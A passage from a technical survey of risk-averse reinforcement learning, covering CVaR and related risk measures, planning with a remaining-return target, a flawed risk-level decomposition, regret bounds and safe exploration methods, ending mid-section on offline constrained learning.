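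CVaR at level $\tau$ is easier to explain, since $\tau$ is a share of episodes, but it does not count any episode outside the worst $\tau$. Two policies with the same worst 10% of episodes get the same score at $\tau = 0.1$, even if one of them accomplishes nothing in the other 90%.

These measures all belong to one family, the optimised certainty equivalents (OCEs). Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, write the family as

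$$\mathrm{OCE}_u(R) = \max_b \big\{ b + \mathbb{E}[u(R-b)] \big\}$$

Here $b$ is a target for the return, and the function $u$ values the surplus or deficit $t = R - b$.

| Measure | $u(t)$ | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $t$ | How widely returns vary |
| Variance penalty | $t - ct^2$ | Whether a surprise is good or bad |
| Entropic risk | $(1-e^{-\eta t})/\eta$ | No outcome, but $\eta$ has no direct meaning as a share of episodes |
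| CVaR | $-\max(-t,0)/\tau$ | All returns above the worst share $\tau$ |
| Mean and CVaR mixed | $\kappa_1\max(t,0)-\kappa_2\max(-t,0)$ | No outcome, but the designer must choose two numbers |

The mixed measure equals $\kappa_1\mathbb{E}[R] + (1-\kappa_1)\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(R)$ when $\kappa_2 = \kappa_1 + (1-\kappa_1)/\tau$. With equal weights and $\tau = 0.1$, each unit of surplus is weighted by 0.5 and each unit of deficit by 5.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that this lesser-known measure may be more relevant in practice, and it seems a sensible default when a policy has to be useful as well as risk-averse.

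A designer must also decide which uncertainty the measure applies to. The formulas above concern chance events, such as B's collisions, which would continue however much the learner knew. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, instead apply CVaR to uncertainty about the model. Their agent averages over the least favourable of the models that remain plausible, and its pessimism shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data. With enough data the agent becomes indifferent to risk and would prefer B to A, because the approach protects against uncertainty about the model but not against chance events.

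### Turning CVaR into ordinary planning

For CVaR, the OCE formula becomes

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(R) = \max_b \Big\{ b - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(b-R)^+]}{\tau} \Big\}$$

The shortfall $(b-R)^+$ is the amount by which the return misses the target $b$, or zero if the return reaches it. Raising $b$ slightly raises the first term by the same amount, but also raises the expected shortfall in proportion to the probability of missing the target. The two effects balance when that probability is $\tau$, so the best target is the highest return among the worst fraction $\tau$ of outcomes.

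This form helps because the expected shortfall for a fixed $b$ is an ordinary average, and standard planning methods can minimise averages. The planner only needs to know how much of the target remains. Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, sets out the calculation for an episode of $H$ steps:

1. Add the remaining target $b$ to the state. After each reward $r$, replace $b$ with $b - r$.
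2. Charge nothing until the episode ends, then charge whatever part of the target is left: $V_{H+1}(s,b) = b^+$.
3. Work backwards from the last step, choosing in each state the action with the lowest expected charge: $V_h(s,b) = \min_a \mathbb{E}[V_{h+1}(s', b-r)]$.
4. Choose the starting target that maximises $b - V_1(s_1,b)/\tau$.

Wang and colleagues prove that the same construction works for every OCE, with $u$ in place of the shortfall. The policy can be deterministic, as *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) notes for CVaR, but its actions must depend on the reward collected so far.

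### A policy that must remember its earnings

Consider a task with two stages and $\tau = 0.75$. The first stage pays 0 or 10 with equal chance. The agent then takes either a sure 2 or an even gamble on 0 or 6. There are four policies:

| Policy | Returns | Mean | CVaR at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 2 or 12 (½ each) | 7 | 5.33 |
| Always gamble | 0, 6, 10 or 16 (¼ each) | 8 | 5.33 |
| Gamble after 0, safe after 10 | 0 (¼), 6 (¼), 12 (½) | 7.5 | 6 |
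| Safe after 0, gamble after 10 | 2 (½), 10 (¼), 16 (¼) | 7.5 | 4.67 |

For the always-safe policy, the worst 75% of episodes contain all the returns of 2 and half of the returns of 12, so the CVaR is (0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 12)/0.75 = 5.33. The best policy chooses differently after a reward of 0 than after a reward of 10, which an agent that observes only "stage two" can't do.

Planning with a starting target of 12 finds the best policy. If the first stage pays 0, the remaining target is still 12. The sure 2 leaves a shortfall of 10, while the gamble leaves 12 or 6, an average of 9, so the agent gambles. If the first stage pays 10, the remaining target is 2. The sure 2 meets it exactly, while the gamble leaves an average shortfall of 1, so the agent takes the sure 2. The expected shortfall is (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5, and the score is 12 − 4.5/0.75 = 6. Starting targets of 10 and 16 both give 5.33.

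This risk-averse policy gambles when it is behind, because neither action can reach the target and the gamble has the higher mean. That may surprise a designer who expects it to be cautious everywhere. It returns 0 in a quarter of episodes, whereas the always-safe policy never returns less than 2. Playing safe after 0 is better only when $\tau$ is below 0.375. If a return of 0 meant a wrecked machine, $\tau = 0.75$ would be a bad choice.

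Wang and colleagues tested two algorithms on a similar task with $\tau = 0.25$, where the best policy scores 0.75 and no policy without memory can exceed 0.5. The algorithm that explores optimistically averaged 0.75, and the one that adjusts the policy gradually averaged 0.71. Neural-network versions first settled on a policy without memory, after about 2,000 steps, and found the best policy only after about 8,000. Anyone who stopped training early could easily have mistaken the plateau for the final result.

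The remaining target can take any value, so a computer has to round it. Chen shows that rounding rewards to multiples of $w$ lowers CVaR by at most $Hw/\tau$ per episode, for returns between 0 and 1. With ten steps ($H = 10$) and $\tau = 0.1$, keeping that loss below 0.01 requires a grid of about 10,000 starting targets. This is manageable for a small task, but the grid multiplies the computation in every state.

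The table $V$ doesn't depend on $\tau$, which the planner uses only to choose the starting target. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) uses this to compute the values for all targets in a single run. In its navigation test, the learned values had converged after 50,000 training iterations. As $\tau$ fell, the agent increasingly took a longer route that avoided craters, and at small $\tau$ it had a better CVaR than an agent that maximised the mean.

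### Risk of the whole return or risk at every step

Applying the measure once to the total gives a static risk, $\rho(r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \dots)$. A nested risk applies it at every step:

$$\rho\big(r_1 + \rho(r_2 + \rho(r_3 + \dots))\big)$$

Nested risk has the advantage of time consistency. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) defines this property by comparing two streams of costs. If both have the same cost today, and one is no riskier than the other from tomorrow onwards, that stream must also be no riskier when judged today.

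Static CVaR lacks this property. In the two-stage task at $\tau = 0.7$, gambling after 0 and playing safe after 10 is still the best plan, with a score of 5.57. But if the first stage yields 0 and the agent then evaluates only the remaining stage, again at $\tau = 0.7$, the gamble scores 1.71, which is less than the sure 2. The agent therefore abandons its plan, although nothing unexpected has happened. An agent that replans this way always plays safe, and its CVaR over whole episodes is only 4.86. Carrying the remaining target forward prevents the reversal, because the agent then keeps minimising the same shortfall.

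Nested risk is easier to compute because it has a recursion like the one for expected reward, and its best policy doesn't need to depend on past earnings. But its value is hard to interpret, as *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) points out. At $\tau = 0.75$, the gamble alone has a CVaR of 2, the same as the safe option, so nested CVaR gives all four policies a score of 5.33. Their actual averages over the worst 75% of episodes range from 4.67 to 6. Nested CVaR therefore overestimates one policy and underestimates another, and gives no reason to choose between them.

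Entropic risk is an exception, because its static and nested versions are the same. The exponential of a sum is a product, so past rewards multiply every option's score by the same factor and don't change which option is best. In the two-stage task, an agent with $\eta$ below about 0.24 gambles and one with a higher $\eta$ takes the safe option, whatever reward it received in the first stage. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adopts entropic risk because it is time-consistent. In tests by Wang and colleagues, policies without memory were optimal for entropic risk but not for CVaR or the variance penalty.

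Time consistency is partly a matter of definition. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) notes that a static risk problem has more than one valid set of planning equations, and that whether a policy counts as consistent can depend on which set is used. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) takes any policy that no other policy uniformly beats and constructs a nested measure under which it is time consistent. Time consistency therefore seems a weak reason to give up a measure that people can understand. When the safety requirement concerns whole episodes, as in "the worst 5% of runs must average at least this much", static CVaR expresses it directly. Nested or entropic risk makes more sense for a process that never ends, which has no total to evaluate.

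Nested CVaR also has numerical problems. *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning* (Wu, Lei and Huang, 2026) studies an algorithm that estimates the edge of the tail and the value of each action together. When the tail is the worst 20% of outcomes, underestimating its edge by 1 can shift the learning target by 4. The paper's adaptive training schedule cut the average inconsistency in the learned action values by 85%. In a test on Bitcoin prices, the policy earned 23.6% with a volatility of 9.6%, while holding the currency earned 35.4% with a volatility of 47.9%. A risk-averse investor would want that trade-off, but the result comes from one asset over one test period.

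### An error in a popular algorithm

Many researchers disliked the remaining target because it is unbounded and continuous. In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed to track a risk level between 0 and 1 instead. Their method starts from a different description of CVaR, in which an imaginary opponent may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to $1/\tau$, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. For a fixed policy, this gives a correct rule for splitting CVaR over the next states:

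$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(R) = \min_{\xi} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\xi(s')\;\mathrm{CVaR}_{\tau\xi(s')}(R \mid s')$$

The opponent chooses the multipliers $\xi$, which set the risk level of each next state $s'$ to $\tau\xi(s')$. Chow and colleagues then let the planner choose the best action separately for each state and risk level. Several later algorithms used the method, and researchers applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles.

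Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that this can return suboptimal policies, however finely it divides the risk levels. In their counterexample, $\tau = 0.5$ and the agent starts in one of two states with equal chance. In state 1 it can take a sure 0 or a gamble that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. State 2 pays 10. Taking the sure 0 gives a CVaR of 0, because the worst half of episodes return 0, and taking the gamble gives −14. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the algorithm computes 4.

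The error arises because the algorithm lets the planner choose its action after seeing the opponent's weights, whereas in reality the policy is fixed first and the opponent responds with the worst weights for it. When the opponent puts a lot of weight on state 1, the risk level there rises and the planner prefers the gamble. With less weight, the planner takes the sure 0. The opponent's best choice is a weight of 0.6, where both actions are worth 0 and the total is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. No real policy can achieve this value, because it has to commit to an action in state 1. Since the two actions tie at that weight, an arbitrary tie-break could even select the gamble.

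Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, prove that the computed value is never below the policy's true CVaR. Any error therefore makes the policy look safer than it is, which is worse for a safety method than making it look riskier. They also show that no repair to the method can produce a single policy that is optimal for every starting risk level, which was its main attraction. In a three-action variant of the counterexample, starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to the same state with a current level of 0.5, but each requires a different action there. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

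The error affects neither the method that tracks the remaining target nor the evaluation of a fixed policy whose actions ignore the risk level. A user with a policy from the faulty method can run it many times in a simulator and compute the CVaR of the returns. A result clearly below the planned value would reveal the problem.

### Policy-gradient methods

Planning over every state and target becomes impossible for a robot with many sensors. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the parameters $\theta$ of a policy, such as the weights of a neural network, after each batch of episodes. For CVaR, the standard estimate of the direction of improvement is

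$$\frac{1}{\tau N}\sum_{i:\,R_i \le q} (R_i - q)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

where $N$ is the number of episodes and $q$ is the return at the edge of the worst share $\tau$. Because $R_i - q$ is never positive, each update makes the actions from the worst episodes less likely. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, describe two consequences, besides the waste of data. The policy can't learn from its successes, since good episodes lie outside the sum. And if all the worst episodes have the same return, $R_i - q$ is zero for each of them and learning stops. This is likely early in training, when most attempts fail in the same way.

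Mead and colleagues keep every episode but cap its return at $C$, then maximise the average of $\min(R, C)$. This is equivalent to the remaining-target method, because $\min(R,C) = C - (C-R)^+$. They prove that the method finds the best CVaR policy if $C$ is the upper edge of that policy's own worst share of returns. In the two-stage task, a cap of 12 gives the best policy an average capped return of 7.5, against 7 for always playing safe or always gambling. A cap of 16 leaves every return unchanged, so always gambling would have the highest average, 8.

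Because the correct cap is not known in advance, the algorithm estimates it from recent batches and keeps it at or above a user-set minimum. Mead and colleagues compared the method with the standard gradient and with CVaR-PPO, which applies PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, to the worst episodes only. In a maze where the short route sometimes incurs a large penalty, all six runs with capping found the best CVaR policy, compared with two of six for CVaR-PPO and none for the standard gradient. In a betting game with an 80% chance of winning each bet, training with the standard gradient produced a policy that bet nothing. On a driving task, CVaR-PPO did about as well as capping, except that two of its eight runs never learned to reach the goal.

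The results depend heavily on the minimum cap. In the mazes, setting it to the theoretically correct value made the results worse, because the policy settled on the short route before it had discovered the long one. In a simulated lunar landing, the minimum had to come from a policy already trained to maximise the mean, and that training took another 400,000 steps. Mead and colleagues chose tasks in which the risk-averse policy differs sharply from the ordinary one. The method seems to improve on discarding episodes, but users will probably need to try several minimum caps.

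Mixing a risk-averse policy with an ordinary one is another way to make learning easier. According to *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026), this works mainly when the two policies agree in most situations. The lunar landing test supports this, since the two policies land on opposite sides and the mixture learned only the ordinary policy.

### Distributional methods

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the distribution of returns that could follow each action. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a common design, in which a neural network outputs $K$ quantiles for every action. With $K = 20$, the quantiles lie at cumulative probabilities of 2.5%, 7.5% and so on up to 97.5%. Averaging the lowest two quantiles gives an estimate of the CVaR at 10%, which the agent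 can use to compare actions.

Choosing the action with the best CVaR at every step doesn't maximise the CVaR of the whole return, however accurate the quantile estimates are. In the two-stage task at $\tau = 0.7$, this rule would always choose the safe action and score 4.86 instead of 5.57. Wang and colleagues warn that such algorithms can even diverge, because they aren't based on a consistent planning equation.

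The remedy is again to add past rewards to the state. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) does this for a broad class of objectives that includes CVaR, and combines it with DQN, a standard deep-learning agent. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) extends the approach to other ways of discounting future rewards. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) optimises static spectral risk measures, which average the quantiles with more weight on the worse ones and so avoid CVaR's sharp cut-off. Its algorithm has convergence guarantees, but the step that adjusts the objective to the estimated returns gives only a lower bound, so the final policy may not be optimal.

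A learned distribution also lets the user change the risk preference after training. *RS-Diffuser* (2026) generates candidate plans and uses estimated return distributions to steer towards those that suit the chosen measure. It had the best overall results on a benchmark that adds rare, severe penalties to simulated robot tasks, beating both ordinary methods and methods trained for one fixed risk objective. This flexibility helps when the designer is unsure about $\tau$, but it relies on the network's estimate of the tail, where it has the fewest examples.

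## What risk aversion costs in data and whether it makes training safe

Risk-averse learning is slow because it relies on bad episodes, which are rare. At τ = 0.05, the tail contains only the worst 20 episodes in a batch of 400. The learner also has to go through some bad episodes to learn from them, so a risk-averse objective doesn't necessarily make training safe.

### Why a tail takes longer to learn

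Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, derive the minimum amount of data needed from two nearly identical choices. Each returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose the choices fail in 5% and 4% of episodes, and τ = 0.05, so that CVaR is the average return over the worst 5% of episodes. Under the first choice, those episodes are all failures, so its CVaR is 0. Under the second, a fifth of them are successes, so its CVaR is 0.2.

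The gap in the objective is large, but to find it the learner has to detect a one-percentage-point difference in the failure rate. At two standard errors, that takes about 3,400 episodes of each choice. With τ = 0.1 and failure rates of 10% and 8%, the CVaR gap is again 0.2, but detecting it takes about 1,600 episodes of each. A learner that maximises the mean could detect a gap of 0.2, say between success rates of 40% and 60%, with about 50 episodes of each. In general, detecting a CVaR gap of Δ takes on the order of $1/(\tau\Delta^2)$ episodes.

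### Regret bounds for entropic risk

Regret in risk-sensitive learning compares risk scores instead of average returns. For CVaR it is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mathrm{CVaR}^*_\tau-\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(R(\pi_k))\big)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy that the learner runs in episode $k$ and $\mathrm{CVaR}^*_\tau$ is the best achievable value.

In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved the first bounds of this kind for entropic risk. They assume finitely many states and actions, unknown transition probabilities, and episodes of $H$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Their upper bound grows exponentially with $\eta H^2$, where $\eta$ is the strength of risk aversion. They also prove that some exponential dependence on $\eta$ and $H$ is unavoidable. The entropic score stays between 0 and $H$, like the return itself, so this dependence isn't an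 effect of units.

A year later, Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, removed a factor of $e^{\eta H^2}$ from the upper bound. The earlier proof had multiplied the estimation error by up to $e^{\eta H}$ at each of the $H$ steps. The new proof tracks the exponential of the value instead, so the multiplier at each step depends only on that step's reward. Apart from terms that grow polynomially with the size of the problem, the new bound is

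$$\frac{e^{\eta H}-1}{\eta H}\,\sqrt{K}$$

For $H = 10$ and $\eta = 0.5$, the factor they removed is about $5\times10^{21}$ and the remaining one is about 29. Average regret over $K$ episodes falls as $1/\sqrt{K}$, so with a factor of 29 the learner needs roughly 870 times as many episodes as a nearly risk-neutral one to get the same bound.

A simple example shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose a policy normally returns 10 but returns 0 in one episode out of 148. The failures lower its mean by less than 0.07 but lower its entropic score at $\eta = 0.5$ by about 1.4. The learner can't estimate the score until it has seen several of these failures, and events that affect the score this much become exponentially rarer as $\eta H$ grows.

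### Regret bounds for CVaR

CVaR avoids the exponential increase in data. Wang, Kallus and Sun assume finitely many states and actions, known reward distributions, unknown transitions, and total returns between 0 and 1. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, they prove that any algorithm's expected regret on the hardest problems is at least a constant times $\sqrt{SAK/\tau}$. Their algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors if returns satisfy a continuity condition. Without that condition, their proven bound is weaker, but it still improves on the first CVaR bound, proved by Bastani and colleagues in 2022, by a factor of $S\sqrt{H}$.

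| Result | Condition on returns | Leading term | Episodes needed at τ = 0.05, relative to τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, general bound | none | $\sqrt{SAK}/\tau$ | 400 times |
| Wang and colleagues, sharper bound | continuous | $\sqrt{SAK/\tau}$ | 20 times |
| Chen | none | $\sqrt{SAK/\tau}$ | 20 times |

The last column comes from dividing the leading term by $K$ to get average regret. Under the sharper rate, average regret is proportional to $\sqrt{1/(\tau K)}$, so $K$ must grow in proportion to $1/\tau$ to keep it constant. A 5% tail needs 20 times as many episodes as the mean, and a 1% tail needs 100 times as many.

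The continuity condition requires the returns of every policy to have a probability density above some fixed minimum. Many safety problems violate it. For example, a cart that either hits the end stop or doesn't has returns concentrated at a few values. Chen removed the condition in 2026 without changing the algorithm. The proof bounds the variance of the shortfall. Because the shortfall lies between 0 and 1, its variance is never above its mean. The algorithm never picks a target whose estimated mean shortfall exceeds τ, because a target of zero would then score better. The variance is therefore at most τ plus the estimation error, whatever the distribution.

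The remaining terms of Chen's bound still grow with $1/\tau$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the leading term dominates them only once the number of episodes $K$ exceeds both $S^2A^2H^4/\tau^2$ and $S^3AH^2/\tau$. For a small problem with 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and τ = 0.05, the first threshold is ten billion episodes. The factor of 20 therefore seems useful as a rule of thumb for planning an experiment, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it for runs of realistic length.

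The reduction described earlier also gives regret guarantees for all optimised certainty equivalents, although Chen notes that its sharp bound for CVaR relied on the same continuity condition.

### Optimism under a risk-averse goal

To achieve these rates, the learner has to explore, and it does so by giving unfamiliar actions the benefit of the doubt. Before each episode, CVaR-UCBVI does the following:

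1. It estimates the transition probabilities from the number of times each transition has occurred.
2. Working backwards from the last step, it computes the expected shortfall of each action in each state and for each remaining target, and subtracts a bonus. In the simpler version the bonus is $\sqrt{L/N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the learner has tried the action there and $L$ is a logarithmic term.
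3. It picks the action with the smallest result in every state, and the starting target with the best estimated CVaR.

Subtracting the bonus makes an unfamiliar action look safer than the data suggest, because a smaller shortfall is better. The entropic algorithms of Fei and colleagues do the same when they are risk-averse, subtracting a bonus from the estimated average of $e^{-\eta R}$, which should also be small.

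If the learner has never tried an action, the bonus normally exceeds the largest possible shortfall, so the algorithm sets the estimated shortfall to zero, the best possible value. On the cart-pole, driving at full speed towards the end stop would look perfect until the learner had tried it. Greater risk aversion doesn't help, because the bonus grows with it. In the version of the algorithm for a single choice, the bonus measured in units of CVaR grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{1/\tau}$ as τ falls, so a learner with τ = 0.05 adds at least 4.5 times as much for unfamiliarity as one that maximises the mean. It needs the larger bonus because its estimates of the tail are less reliable.

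Learners without an exploration bonus have to explore some other way. For the first 60% of its samples, the adaptive CVaR algorithm of Wu and colleagues picks the action it has tried least in the current state, and then it favours the best one. This is harmless on historical Bitcoin prices, but on a physical machine the algorithm would try dangerous actions as often as the others during this phase.

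### Chance events and lack of knowledge

A risk-averse learner could also penalise unfamiliar actions. Whether it does depends on which uncertainty the risk measure covers. Fei and colleagues use the standard terms: aleatoric uncertainty for chance events and epistemic uncertainty for lack of knowledge. (Not every paper follows this usage, so readers should check the definitions.)

Suppose a learner has tried action X 100 times with an average return of 1.0, and action Y four times with an average return of 0.9. Each return is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so the standard errors of the two averages are 0.1 and 0.5.

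| How the learner scores an action | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average plus two standard errors | 1.20 | 1.90 | Y |
| CVaR over the worst 10% of episodes, plus two standard errors | −0.55 | 0.15 | Y |
| CVaR over the worst 10% of plausible averages | 0.82 | 0.02 | X |

Penalising chance events lowers both scores by 1.75, because the two actions are equally variable, so the learner still explores Y. Penalising lack of knowledge lowers Y's score much more, so the learner stays with X. If it always chose this way, it would never find out whether Y is better.

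Wang and Zhou's method, which applies CVaR to uncertainty about the model, therefore needs a source of exploration. It draws a limited number of models from those that remain plausible and runs the policy that is best for that sample. A favourable draw will sometimes make Y look good. An optimism bonus would also encourage exploration, but it would work against the pessimism, and choosing random actions at a fixed rate would make regret grow in proportion to the length of the run. A more risk-averse user draws more models, so the sample is more likely to include the unfavourable ones. Wang and Zhou prove that the average regret per step, measured against the policy with the best mean return, still falls to zero.

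Penalising lack of knowledge is closer to what people usually mean by caution during learning, since harm often comes from actions nobody has tried. But it doesn't account for chance events, so a system that faces both dangers also needs a penalty for randomness in outcomes. The two penalties can conflict, because estimating the chance of a rare failure requires repeated trials, which the first penalty discourages.

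### When a learner ignores its successes

Some risk-averse learners fail even with plenty of data. Standard policy-gradient methods for CVaR, for example, update the policy using only the worst episodes, so they stop learning if those episodes all have the same return. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call this "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

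The example is a maze with a short path and a long one. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses one point per step, up to 32. A guard watches the short path in 20% of episodes and imposes a random penalty that averages 32 points. The short path has the higher mean return, because the penalty averages 6.4 points over all episodes. But in the worst 5% of crossings the penalty averages about 76 points, so the long path has the better CVaR.

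The standard method never learned the long path, although the agent took it in up to half of the episodes in a batch. None of those episodes was among the worst 5%, so none was used to update the policy. In most updates, the agent had met no guard and had not reached the target in any of the worst episodes. These episodes all had the same return, −32, so the gradient was zero.

Larger batches make this worse. Suppose a share $\beta$ of episodes have the same lowest return, and $\beta$ is larger than τ. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the probability of escaping within $n$ updates of $N$ episodes is at most

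$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\tau)^2}$$

With τ = 0.05, β = 0.25, 400 episodes per update and a million updates, this is about one in 80 million.

The fix, CeSoR, has two parts. The optimiser starts with τ = 1, which includes every episode, and gradually lowers τ to the target over the first 80% of training. A sampler also learns which conditions produce bad returns, such as a guard with a high fee, and generates them more often. The algorithm reweights these episodes to correct for the oversampling. In the maze, only the combination found the long path. With the gradual schedule alone, the agent learned the short path because it was not risk-averse enough early in training. With the sampler alone, it still ignored its successful episodes. Starting from a policy trained to maximise the mean return didn't help, since that policy already preferred the short path.

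In a simulated driving task, the agent had to follow an erratic driver closely for 30 seconds. The driver braked hard in about 4% of episodes, and the objective was CVaR at the 1% level. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28% lower than the baselines', and it avoided the rare accidents that the learner that ignored risk had. The standard CVaR method did worse on CVaR than that learner. In a third task, allocating servers to handle user requests, the standard method kept eight servers running at all times, while CeSoR kept five and added more at peak load.

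These results against the standard method are convincing, but CeSoR requires control over the training conditions. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that a company collecting driving data could choose riskier hours of the day. On real roads, this would make training more dangerous to make the final policy safer. Mead and colleagues' return cap, described in the previous section, also lets the learner use its successes, but doesn't require seeking out bad conditions.

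### Tail limits with active exploration

Other methods constrain the tail of the cost distribution and handle exploration separately. *SAMBA* (Cowen-Rivers, Palenicek and colleagues, 2022) uses a Gaussian process to learn how a system moves, trains the policy inside that model, and then runs the policy on the system to collect more data. The policy minimises a weighted sum of task cost and an exploration term, subject to a limit on the CVaR of the safety cost.

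SAMBA's exploration term measures how much a prediction would change if one data point were missing. Far from all the data, the prediction would hardly change, so the agent gains almost nothing by going there and explores new states near those it already knows. Ordinary active learning would instead send the agent to the states where the model is most uncertain. These are often the unsafe states, because a safe learner rarely visits unsafe states. SAMBA's approach works only if most of the data come from safe states, which the CVaR limit is meant to ensure.

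The following results are for a simulated cart with a double pendulum. SPPO limits the expected cost and learns without a model of the system, while PPILCO learns a model but has no safety limit.

| Method | Steps used in training | Safety cost during training | Unsafe steps in 10,000 test steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 1,000,000 | 65,000 | 1,000 |
| PPILCO | 6,000 | 97 | 7,100 |
| SAMBA without active exploration | 6,000 | 62 | 1,200 |
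| SAMBA | 5,000 | 52 | 850 |

Learning a model accounts for most of the reduction in harm during training because it cuts the number of steps by a factor of more than 150. The CVaR limit and the exploration term together roughly halve the remaining harm. The limit has a much larger effect on the final policy, where it reduces the unsafe steps from 7,100 to 1,200, but 8.5% of the full method's test steps are still in the unsafe region. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee and expect the cautious exploration to be too restrictive for tasks such as teaching a humanoid robot to walk.

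Yang (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, uses separate algorithms for the safety of the final policy and safety during training. For the final policy, WCSAC limits the CVaR of the accumulated safety cost. It can estimate the cost distribution with a normal distribution, which is simple but may underestimate the tail, or with learned quantiles, which lead to more conservative behaviour.

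To make training safer, Yang first trains a guide policy in a controlled setting such as a laboratory, where unsafe trials are acceptable. The guide is given no task and learns to visit as wide a range of states as possible while keeping the safety cost low. When a new policy is then trained on the real task, where unsafe trials are not acceptable, the guide helps to choose actions as a backup policy. The new policy also learns to imitate the guide in situations where its own behaviour is still unreliable, and this influence fades as training progresses. The approach moves the harm to the laboratory rather than removing it, and it depends on the laboratory having the same dangers as the real setting.

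### Does low regret count as safe exploration?

Researchers disagree about whether risk aversion makes training safe, partly because they mean different things by "safe". Wang and colleagues write that low CVaR regret "guarantees safe exploration". They reason that regret counts every policy the learner runs, so a learner with low regret must run policies with nearly optimal tails in almost all episodes.

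Cowen-Rivers and colleagues distinguish a safe policy from a safe learning process. They note that safe learning generally requires assumptions about the system and a safe policy to start from. They do without these and accept some safety violations during training. Yang's separate algorithms reflect the same distinction.

The second view seems right for safety during learning. A regret bound proportional to $\sqrt{K}$ allows about a thousand ruinous episodes in a million, ignoring constants, and they could all come at the start. Low CVaR regret is still worth having because it is a stronger property than a safe final policy. It may be enough when losses are limited and recoverable, as for a trading system with a small stake, but it isn't enough for the brain implant.

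### Bounding the tail of harm during training

A regret bound for CVaR controls the tail of each policy's returns, but not how badly a whole training run can go. Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025) point out this gap in *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* and study the regret of whole runs for learners that maximise the mean. They bound the probability that total regret exceeds any given level, whereas earlier work usually bounded average regret or regret at one chosen confidence level.

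Their algorithm has a setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that controls how long it keeps exploring. Its exploration bonus contains a term that grows with $K^\alpha$, where $K$ is the number of episodes, instead of the usual $\log K$. For 10,000 episodes and $\alpha = 0.5$, $K^\alpha$ is 100, while $\log K$ is about 9. A larger $\alpha$ raises the bound on average regret but makes extremely bad runs less likely, probably because the learner is less likely to abandon a good action after early bad luck. This trade-off is awkward for safety because the algorithm protects against bad runs by trying uncertain actions more often.

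*Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (Bongole, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) applies CVaR to the total regret of a run, averaging over the worst share τ of outcomes when the problem is drawn at random from the least favourable distribution. For a fixed number of states, the upper bound grows with $H\sqrt{AK}\,\log(1/\tau)$ and the lower bound with $H\sqrt{AK\log(1/\tau)}$, ignoring constants and other logarithms. These rates differ by a factor of about 1.7 at τ = 0.05, and closing the gap is an open problem. Both grow much more slowly as τ shrinks than the $\sqrt{1/\tau}$ rate for the CVaR of returns, because this regret depends on the policies' mean performance, not on the random returns of individual episodes.

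For the same reason, neither result bounds harm. If the goal is to minimise the average cost in the earlier cart example, a learner that ran Policy B from the start would have no regret, despite its collisions. A bound on harm would have to cover the costs that actually occur:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} C_k\Big)\le \text{limit}$$

Here $C_k$ is the cost incurred in episode $k$, and the CVaR averages over the worst share τ of complete training runs. None of the regret bounds above provides such a guarantee. A proof would probably need the kind of prior knowledge that safe Bayesian optimisation requires, such as a known safe policy and a bound on how quickly danger can increase, because otherwise the first trial of an unknown action could exceed any limit. Testing the guarantee would also take many training runs, because each run yields only one value of the total, and 20 runs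 would include, on average, only one from the worst 5%.

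## Learning a constrained policy from logged data

Constrained offline policy optimisation learns a policy from a fixed set of logs, so the risk begins only when someone runs that policy. Until then, the learner has to estimate the new policy's constraint cost from data collected by a different policy.

Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, write the problem with two limits:

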